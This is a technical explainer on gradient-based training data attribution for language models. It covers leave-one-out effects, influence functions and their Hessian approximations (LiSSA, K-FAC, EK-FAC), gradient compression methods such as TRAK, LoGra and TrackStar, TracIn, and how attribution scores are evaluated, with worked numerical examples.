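# Tracing a model's outputs to its training data with gradients: methods and limits

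## What it means to trace an output to training examples

Training data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for how much it contributed to something the model does. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives of the model's error, without retraining the model.

A program that summarises news stories might be given a report of a football match that England won and write that China won, even though the report never mentions China. Some of the article-and-summary pairs in the training data presumably pushed the model towards this mistake, and whoever maintains the program would like to find and delete them. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) produced this error on purpose by replacing "England" with "China" in some of the training summaries, so they knew in advance which examples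 caused it.

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called its parameters (θ), and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into probabilities for the next word. The loss L measures how badly the model does on one example. To compute it, we take minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word of the target, then add up the results. A word with probability 0.6 adds 0.51, and a word with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training by gradient descent picks examples, computes their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

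The query is the output or behaviour whose training origins one wants to find. For the summariser, it is the article together with the wrong summary, and the usual quantity to track is the loss on that pair. A low loss means that the model is likely to write "China", so a training example that lowers the query loss contributes to the error, even though a lower loss is normally desirable. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore avoids the terms "helpful" and "harmful", and calls examples that lower the query loss proponents and examples that raise it opponents.

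### Removing one example

The most literal way to find out what an example z contributed is to train the model with everything, train it again without z, and compare. The difference in the query loss is the leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of z on q = L(q, θ without z) − L(q, θ)

A positive value means that the query loss goes up when z is gone, so z was a proponent.

Scoring a whole training set this way takes one retraining per example. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked with a text collection of 365 million examples and a model of 8 billion parameters. Pretraining that model another 365 million times is not feasible.

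Retraining also introduces random variation, because two runs on identical data end in different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. The effect of one missing example is usually small next to this variation, so measuring it takes many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, for a small network, models that each lack a different example give such similar distributions of outputs that the differences appear only in averages over many random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure leave-one-out effects for just 50 examples in GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing.

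The leave-one-out effect may also not always be the right target. Garima and colleagues point out that if the training set holds two copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, even when the two together matter a great deal. The same problem arises throughout the England–China case, because Ladhak and colleagues altered 2,383 summaries and removing any one of them leaves 2,382 others. A leave-one-out effect near zero therefore does not show that an example is unimportant. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the definition assumes a single best set of parameters for each training set. Large neural networks generally have many, so "the model without z" is ambiguous.

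### From one training step to a dot product

Gradient methods avoid the retraining by starting from something much smaller, namely what a single training step on z does to the query loss. The step changes the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

For a small move, the change in any smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied, entry by entry, with the move, and then summed. (This is the dot product, written with a raised dot.) For the query loss that gives

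L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ ∇L(q, θ) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

A small gradient step on a training example z changes the query loss by about minus the learning rate η times the dot product of the loss gradients on z and on the query. If the dot product is positive, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on the query, and z is a proponent. The approximation's error is of order η².

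This can be checked by hand in a model with two parameters, a and b. The model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), the loss is half the squared error, every target is 1, and both parameters start at 0. The gradient is then the error (prediction minus target) times the input. For a query with input (2, 1), the prediction is 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−2, −1). For each of three possible training examples, the table shows the effect of taking one step on that example at a learning rate of 0.01.

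| Training input | Its gradient | Dot product with the query's gradient | Estimated change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 3 | −0.03 | −0.02955 |
| (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | −1 | +0.01 | +0.01005 |

The estimates are accurate because the step is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first example's estimated change is −0.3 and the true change is −0.255. At a learning rate of 1, the estimate is −3, which is impossible because the query loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. The step actually overshoots, and the query loss rises by 1.5.

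The dot product also grows with the length of the gradients. If the first training example had a target of 10 instead of 1, its gradient would be (−10, −10), which points in the same direction but makes the score ten times as large. An example that the model fits badly can therefore rank near the top for many unrelated queries. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a known problem. The simple fix is to divide each gradient by its length.

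One step at one checkpoint is a long way from a whole training run without z. There are two main ways to close the gap. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up the dot products over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. Influence functions use the end of training only, and put between the two gradients the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. (Papers disagree about the sign. A positive TracIn score marks a proponent, whereas in Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises the query loss.)

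### Cause, support and resemblance

A training example can cause an output, support it, or resemble it, and these relations are easy to confuse. In the summariser's case, the altered summaries caused the mistake. A correct report that the Chinese team won a match would support "China won" as a claim about the world, but may have had no part in the mistake. A correct summary of some other England match resembles the query in nearly every word, but if anything it makes the model less likely to write "China".

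In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if its content supports the output, for instance because the output follows from it. Such a source need not be in the training data, and it supports the same output equally well whichever model produces it. A contributive source, which helped cause the output, must be a training example, and testing for one means comparing the model with a model trained without that example. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an encyclopaedia page written after training ended can corroborate the figure but cannot have contributed to it.

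Worledge and colleagues also note that "contributed" has more than one meaning. On a loss-based test, a source contributes if removing it significantly changes the loss on the answer. They suggest a stricter test, on which a source contributes only if a model retrained without it gives an answer that no longer supports the original one. A change to "3,475,000 metres" would not count, but a change to "At least 3,000 kilometers" would. Almost all gradient methods estimate loss-based contribution.

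Researchers use "attribution" in two senses. Chang and colleagues use it for support and use "influence" for cause, but "training data attribution" normally refers to cause. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples that led a model to state a particular fact. They distinguished it from ordinary document search, where any text that satisfies the user will do. In their example, a model could learn to state that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

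Resemblance is the easiest of the three to compute and the easiest to mistake for the others. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query states that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. A word-matching search returns, in second place, a sentence with almost the same wording but a figure of 95 million, which contradicts the query. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately constructs similar misleading examples. It trains a model on invented functions that always return the same value, asks for the output of one of them, and adds training documents that copy the question's format exactly but concern a function that no query asks about.

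Even a perfect measure of cause can mislead if the query is too broad. The loss on the wrong summary covers all of its words. Training on an accurate report of another match lowers that loss by making common football phrases more likely, so the report is a real cause of the summary but not of its error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) raises the general concern that a high score for a query with some property may come from a different feature that occurs alongside it.

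### How to judge the scores

Leave-one-out effects are impractical to measure for large training sets, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed removing data in bulk. They draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training set, train a model on each, and record the value of the query for each model. The attribution method predicts that value by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

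Suppose four training examples, A to D, have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, where a higher score means a stronger push towards the query output. The actual values below are made-up log-probabilities of that output.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual value after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A, D | 2 | 2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| B, C | 1 | 3 | −0.9 | 2 |
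| C, D | −1 | 4 | −2.0 | 4 |

Two neighbouring subsets have changed places, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

LDS is attractive because the number of retrainings it needs does not grow with the training set. Park and colleagues give the number as 100 to 500 models in practice. But LDS depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying them all by a hundred leaves it unchanged, so a good LDS does not mean that the predicted sizes are right, as Deng and colleagues note. They also question the assumption that effects add up, which fails for duplicates because two copies of a decisive example do not have twice the effect of one.

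The retraining results and the attribution scores are also both noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates these two sources of randomness. The scores vary with the trained model the method starts from and with random shortcuts in the computation. The same retrained models are used for every query, so each model's random errors are correlated across queries, and testing more queries will not fully average them out. A low LDS can come from bad scores or from too few runs.

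When experimenters know which training examples caused an output, they can treat the scores as a search ranking. Precision at k is the share of the top k examples that caused the output, and recall at k is the share of all the examples that caused it that appear in the top k. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first example that caused the output.

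The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every depth of the list, covers the whole ranking. If three culprits are at positions 1, 2 and 5, precision at 5 is 0.6 and the area, computed as the average of the precision at each culprit, is 0.87. If they are at positions 3, 4 and 5, precision at 5 is still 0.6 but the area drops to 0.48. A random order gives an area about equal to the share of culprits in the data. The England–China swap affected 1.168% of the training set, so chance would give roughly 0.012, and even an area of 0.2 would be far better than that.

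BM25 is the standard baseline for ranking training examples. It is a search-engine formula that scores each text by the words it shares with the query, ignoring word order. It gives more weight to rare words, adds less for each repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long documents. BM25 doesn't use the model, so if a gradient method finds the responsible examples no better than BM25 does, the extra computation on the model hasn't improved the search.

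When even one retraining takes too much compute, Chang and colleagues use what they call a tail-patch step. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved example and measure how much the probability of the query output rises. This measures a causal effect, but it is the effect of adding an example at the end of training, which is very nearly what the dot product already estimates. The test therefore gives only indirect evidence about the original training run.

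Researchers test whether attribution works with several kinds of experiment, which have different strengths. Retraining tests can show whether the scores predict what happens when data is removed, but only for models that take little enough compute to train many times. If experimenters plant errors in the training data, they know which examples a method should find, but planted errors are more uniform than natural ones. With a controlled corpus, experimenters can train one model on everything and another without any text that has a certain property, as Sindlinger and colleagues do. They can then confirm where a behaviour came from before looking at any scores. For large trained models, researchers can often do little more than read the top-ranked examples. This can reveal what sort of text a method picks out at full scale, but it gives little evidence of whether that text influenced the output.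 Park and colleagues call this kind of inspection "often subjective and unreliable".

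## Influence functions: the derivation and its approximations

Statisticians developed influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a data point, long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can move an estimate. Cook and Weisberg developed it into a diagnostic for regression models in a 1980 paper and a 1982 book. Their data sets were tiny, with just 24 data points and ten parameters in one experiment. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. They used the classical formula, and most of the work since then has gone into approximating it for models where the exact calculation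 is impossible.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change, which is awkward for calculus. The derivation therefore gives the example z a small extra weight ε, and asks how the best parameters move as ε varies:

θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

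At ε = 0 this is the ordinary trained model. The example z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n cancels that weight and gives the model trained without z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of ε:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight, and H is the Hessian of R. If H has an inverse, we can solve for the rate:

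θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Moving ε from 0 to −1/n at this constant rate estimates the parameter shift from removing z:

(θ without z) − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

By the chain rule, the query loss changes by its own gradient times that shift:

L(q, θ without z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The left-hand side is the leave-one-out effect. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so most authors drop it and call the rest the influence of z on q. With this sign, a positive influence means removing z would raise the query loss, so z is a proponent. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because they report the effect of increasing z's weight.

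### An example by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for each of four training examples, 0, 2, 4 and 10. With half the squared error as the loss, the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient on an example is θ minus the example, and the Hessian is 1. At θ = 4, a query of 1 has a loss of 4.5 and a gradient of 3.

The gradient for the example 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing the example will shift the mean by −6/4 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives a predicted change in the query loss of −4.5. The actual mean of the remaining numbers is 2, and the query loss falls by 4.

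| Example removed | Its gradient | Predicted new θ | Actual new θ | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 5.33 | +3 | +4.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1.5 | +2.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.5 | 2 | −4.5 | −4 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly but get the sizes wrong, for two reasons. First, the Hessian still includes the curvature of the removed example. The other three examples supply only 3/4 of the curvature, and dividing the estimated shift in θ of −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact shift, −2. This error shrinks as the training set grows, and with a million examples it hardly matters. Second, the estimate treats the query loss as linear in θ. If θ moved to 2.5, the query loss would fall by 3.375, not 4.5. The two errors partly cancel for the example 10 and add up for the example 0.

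### What the inverse Hessian does

In that example H was 1, so the influence was just the dot product of the two gradients. With more parameters, the Hessian can change how training examples rank. Suppose the average loss has a curvature of 100 along parameter a and 1 along parameter b. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (5, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the query are 5 and 1, but after division by the curvature their influences are 0.05 and 1. The first example has the larger gradient, but it lies along a, where moving the parameter sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data.

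Koh and Liang give a real case where the inverse Hessian matters. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product alone counts every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7. With the inverse Hessian included, many of those 7s count as harmful, because the model treats them as quite unlike the test image.

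They also used influence functions to diagnose a skewed data set. They deleted 20 of the 24 children from a training set of diabetic patients, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a logistic regression to predict readmission, and it misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the skew, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

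### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries and is too large to store, let alone invert. The inverse might not even exist, because a neural network's loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others.

Koh and Liang deal with bad curvature by damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H becomes H + λI. A flat direction then has a curvature of λ instead of 0. Damping also shrinks the relative differences in curvature between directions, so a heavily damped influence function is essentially a scaled-down dot product. In the two-parameter example, the second training example still has more influence than the first at λ = 1, at 0.5 against 0.05. At λ = 100, the second has an influence of 0.010 and the first 0.025, which is the same order the plain dot product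 gives.

Most recent methods also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. However, G omits the curvature of the network itself. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) notes that the omitted part is negligible when the model predicts every training example almost perfectly. Language models rarely do, since the next word is often uncertain. The paper adds that the preference for G comes from research on optimisation, where numerical stability matters most, and doesn't show that the omitted part is irrelevant to influence.

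### Solving without forming the matrix

Koh and Liang never built the Hessian. The formula needs only one product per query, s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ), and after that each training example takes a single dot product with s. Multiplying H by a given vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and an iterative solver can find s by doing this many times. One such solver is conjugate gradients. Another, called LiSSA, starts with r = v, where v is the query's gradient, and repeats

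r ← v + (I − H) r

after scaling the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. This adds up the series 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which equals 1/h for any curvature h between 0 and 1. For h = 0.5 the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and soon gets close to 2. For h = 0.01 the answer should be 100, and after a hundred repetitions the total has reached only about 64.

Stopping early therefore underestimates the low-curvature directions, which the inverse is supposed to amplify. Bae and colleagues cite a proof that stopping early is equivalent to adding more damping. LiSSA also estimates H from a few random examples at each step, which adds noise. On a logistic regression with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each, using one example per step. Zhu and Cangelosi warn that LiSSA often takes thousands of iterations for large networks and has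 to start again for each new query.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC approximates the curvature with a matrix simple enough to invert directly. It first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of curvature, and then simplifies each block.

A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the product δaᵀ, a matrix whose entries are all the products of one entry of δ with one entry of a. The layer's block of the Gauss–Newton matrix is an average over examples, which K-FAC splits into two separate averages:

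G = average of (aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of δδᵀ) = A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. (For the usual language-model loss, the δ here come from target words sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the words in the data.) The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so applying it to a gradient matrix V takes two small multiplications:

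(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ V = S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

A layer in GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full block has 5.6 trillion entries, whereas A and S together have only 10 million.

K-FAC's split is exact only if a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent, and in a network they often are not. Suppose a layer has one input, a, and one output, with gradient δ, and that a and δ are both 2 half the time and both 0 the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of δ², also 2, and gets 4. If instead a is 2 when δ is 0, and 0 when δ is 2, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

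EK-FAC corrects these sizes. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that K-FAC finds, makes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and uses those measurements in place of K-FAC's products of eigenvalues. In the one-input case, EK-FAC gets the correct values, 8 and 0. Hong and colleagues point out that in a larger layer the directions can also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models, but their derivation assumes that the true matrix and the approximation have the same eigenvectors, which excludes the error that EK-FAC cannot fix. LiSSA is slow, but it would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough.

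### Compressing the gradients

Even if the inverse is easy to compute, every query needs a gradient for every training example. Each gradient is as large as the model, so storing them all is infeasible, and recomputing them for each batch of queries takes a full pass over the data. Random projection makes the gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a random matrix with D rows, which reduces it to D numbers and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The typical error in a dot product is about 1/√D times the product of the two gradients' norms. At D = 4,096 that is 1.6% of the product, which is negligible for two closely aligned gradients but large enough to hide a weak connection.

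TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, works this way and estimates the curvature inside the compressed space. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025), TRAK also averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. But a full random matrix for the GPT-2 layer above would need 9.7 billion entries. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead multiplies the gradient matrix by a thin random matrix on each side. Compressing the layer's gradient to 64 by 64 numbers then takes two matrices with 245,760 entries in total.

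TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses the same two-sided compression and changes the score. The influence formula is equivalent to multiplying both gradients by H^(−1/2), the square root of the inverse, and taking the dot product of the results. TrackStar divides each result by its length first, so that the score becomes the cosine of the angle between them:

score = cos(H^(−1/2) ∇L(q, θ), H^(−1/2) ∇L(z, θ))

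This keeps large gradients from dominating, but it discards information, because a badly fitted example may have moved the model further than a well-fitted one. The score lies between −1 and 1 and no longer estimates a change in loss.

TrackStar sets H to a weighted mixture of two matrices, one computed from the training gradients and one from the query gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the query matrix reduces the weight of directions that would otherwise dominate the scores, for instance because all the queries have the same format. They also note that both matrices only loosely approximate the true curvature, because they are computed from the words in the data and not from words sampled from the model. The original version of TrackStar also rescales the gradients by statistics that the optimiser collected during training.

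The stored gradients still take up a lot of space. Kreer and colleagues put TrackStar's index at up to 87 terabytes for a web corpus such as C4. *LoRIF* (2026) shrinks this kind of index by approximating each compressed gradient matrix as a column times a row, or as a sum of a few such products. With a single product, a 64-by-64 matrix takes 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096. With 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, scoring with LoGra took 211 seconds, nearly all of it spent loading gradients from disk. The column-and-row form cut this to 11 seconds.

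*LoRIF* also simplifies the curvature. It keeps the r directions in which the training gradients vary most. Each of these, with curvature σ², gets the usual factor of 1/(σ² + λ), and every other direction gets 1/λ, as if it were flat. This reduced the time to 7 seconds. In experiments on GPT-2 small with a fixed amount of storage, it worked better to compress the gradients less in the random projection and then store each one crudely, as a single column times a single row. So the loss from projection seems to matter more than the loss from crude storage, at least on that model. The largest run used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

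### Where neural networks break the assumptions

All these methods approximate a formula whose derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that there is only one minimum, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. These assumptions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but normally none of them holds for neural networks.

Suppose the model for the four numbers had two parameters, a and b, and predicted a + b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount would not change the prediction, so the loss would be flat in that direction and H would have no inverse. Damping makes the formula usable again. With λ = 0.001, it gives a change in a + b of −1.499 when 10 is removed, almost the same as before. With λ = 2, it gives only −0.75, so damping also affects what the formula measures.

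Stopping early causes a different problem. Suppose that training in the one-parameter model stopped at θ = 3, before reaching the mean of 4. If we delete 10 and continue training, θ moves to 2, a change of −1 from the stopping point. If we continue with the full data, θ moves to 4, so deleting 10 changes the result of continued training by −2. The influence formula at θ = 3 predicts −1.75, which is much closer to −2 than to −1.

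Koh and Liang tested the method outside its assumptions on a small image network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished converging. With damping of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, they measured the actual changes by deleting an example and continuing training from the trained parameters, instead of retraining from scratch.

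### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues investigated why influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining a network. They went from true retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measured how far the model's outputs moved at each step. They repeated this for 20 deleted examples per network.

| What changes at this step | Logistic regression (medical data) | Small network (clothing images) | ResNet-20 (digit images) | Two-layer transformer (news text) |
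|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters, not from scratch (warm-start gap) | 0.000 | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Penalise moving away from them (proximity gap) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Remove the effect of simply training for longer (non-convergence gap) | 0.000 | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Replace curves with straight-line approximations (linearisation error) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
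| Solve for the inverse approximately (solver error) | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. For all three neural networks, nearly all of the distance comes from the top three rows. Bae and colleagues call these gaps rather than errors, because each is a difference between two legitimate questions. The actual approximations, in the bottom two rows, contribute little, though they contribute more for the transformer than for the image models.

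They then defined the question that influence functions do answer, and called the answer the proximal Bregman response. It consists of the parameters that minimise

(average change in the model's predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the parameters at the end of training, converged or not. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on z. The last term, which comes from damping, keeps the parameters near θₛ. The first uses a measure of difference called the Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. It ties the model to what it currently predicts, and not to the correct answers, so there is nothing to gain from training for longer.

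On digit images, influence estimates for five kinds of network had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with changes in test loss under the proximal Bregman response, but −0.55 to 0.45 with changes after retraining from scratch. The individual correlations are rough because each network was tested with only twenty deletions, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likens this quantity to fine-tuning near the final parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it as the stated target in applying EK-FAC to large language models. Bae and colleagues argue that it suits most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it is therefore unfair to call the method "fragile".

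The change of question is harder to accept when the goal is to trace causes. In the England–China case, we want to know whether the summariser would have written "China" if the altered summaries had never been in its training data. The proximal Bregman response instead measures how the finished summariser would change if we pushed it to do worse on one altered summary while keeping its predictions on all the others roughly the same. An example that mattered early in training and affected the rest of it may have little effect by this measure.

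Random variation between training runs may also account for some of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues reduced this variation by using the same starting parameters and, for the original length of training, the same order of examples. Variation cannot explain the whole mismatch, because the procedures compute different things.

### Averaging over nearby parameters

Damping makes a flat direction manageable by pretending that it curves. Kreer and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their Bayesian influence function looks at many parameter settings around the trained model and checks whether the loss on z and the loss on q rise and fall together. With the sign used here,

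influence(z, q) = covariance of L(z, θ) and L(q, θ)

where θ varies at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−total training loss − (γ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²)

Settings with a low training loss are more likely, and γ controls how far the search may go from the trained model. Giving z slightly more weight makes settings with a high loss on z less likely. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on q, the average query loss falls at a rate equal to the covariance between the two losses.

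In the example with four numbers and no γ term, θ follows a bell curve around 4 with a variance of 1/4. The covariance between the losses on 10 and on the query is −4.469. The ordinary influence estimate accounts for −4.5 of this, and the remaining 0.031 comes from the curvature of the two losses. Kreer and colleagues prove more generally that when the loss is well behaved, the leading term of the covariance is the classical influence function. With γ included, the leading term is the damped influence function, with γ in the role of λ. The new method adds higher-order terms but still measures the effect of a tiny change in weight, so its estimate is hardly closer than the old one to the true effect of −4.

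To sample the settings, Kreer and colleagues run ordinary gradient steps with added random noise and record the losses. This works for any kind of layer, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional ones. On a small image classifier, their method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long. On a language model with 14 million parameters it did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest language models they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC in a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. That test compared only the computation used, because retraining such large models would have taken too much. The small number of queries also put EK-FAC at a disadvantage, since it does a large initial computation that it can reuse for every query.

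The choice of γ is a bigger worry, because γ is part of the definition of the score and nobody yet has a principled way to set it. It ranged from 300 to 50,000 across the experiments. The conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), list this as an open problem, along with current limits of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

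### Does better curvature give better scores?

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This was not guaranteed, because a more accurate inverse might not improve the scores if the formula measures something other than what people usually want to know. They used networks small enough to allow close comparisons, trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels by eight, and varied the networks' depth and width and the length of training. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the step where K-FAC multiplies eigenvalues together, which EK-FAC corrects.

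Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same correction in a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the candidate sentences nearly identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. When the researchers searched for sentences with a given grammatical property, 56.1% of the top ten results had it under EK-FAC and 55.9% under K-FAC.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues measured the quality of influence scores on small image classifiers. Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients scaled to equal length and measured whether a ranking finds the right kind of sentence. A search for a whole class of sentences can succeed even if the individual scores are inaccurate. Damping may also explain some of the difference, since the exact eigenvalues matter less as damping increases.

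In the language model, a shortcut for applying the curvature with less memory changed the ranking far more than the eigenvalue correction did. When scoring many queries together, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* stores a low-rank approximation of each query's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues compared this with compressing the gradients by random projection, and the two rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. The range is uncertain because they had only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical property.

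## Methods that follow the training run

Influence functions use only the parameters at the end of training. To see what this can miss, suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss. The first step uses example A, whose target is 4, and moves θ to 2. The second uses example B, whose target is 6, and moves θ to 4. The query has a target of 5, so its loss ends at 0.5.

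At θ = 4 the model fits A perfectly, so the gradient on A is zero, and so is A's influence function score. But if we cancel A's step and keep B's, θ ends at 3 and the query loss rises to 2, an effect that can't be seen from the final checkpoint alone.

The order of the examples and the learning rate matter too. If B came first, θ would end at 3.5 instead of 4, and a smaller second step would preserve more of the first example's effect. The assumption that training has reached a minimum is even less realistic when a model trains on one data set and then another, as when a language model is pretrained and then fine-tuned. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that an influence function for the combined data treats the final parameters as optimal for both sets, although the second stage may have made the model forget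 some of what it learned in the first.

### TracIn

TracIn starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. Suppose that each step uses one example. Whenever the run reaches z, we record how far the query loss falls in that step, and then add up these amounts:

ideal score of z for q = sum over the steps t that use z of [L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)]

In the two-step run, A's step lowers the query loss from 12.5 to 4.5 and B's step lowers it from 4.5 to 0.5, so A scores 8 and B scores 4. The scores add up to the total fall of 12. They add up this way in a run of any length, because the loss after one step is the loss before the next.

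To use this definition directly, we would have to know the query before training began. TracIn therefore replaces each change in loss with the dot-product estimate for a small step:

TracIn(z, q) = sum over the steps t that use z of ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here that gives 10 for A and 6 for B. The total is too high because the steps are large, but the estimate is good with realistic step sizes. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps.

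Even so, the formula needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, q) = sum over the checkpoints i of ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

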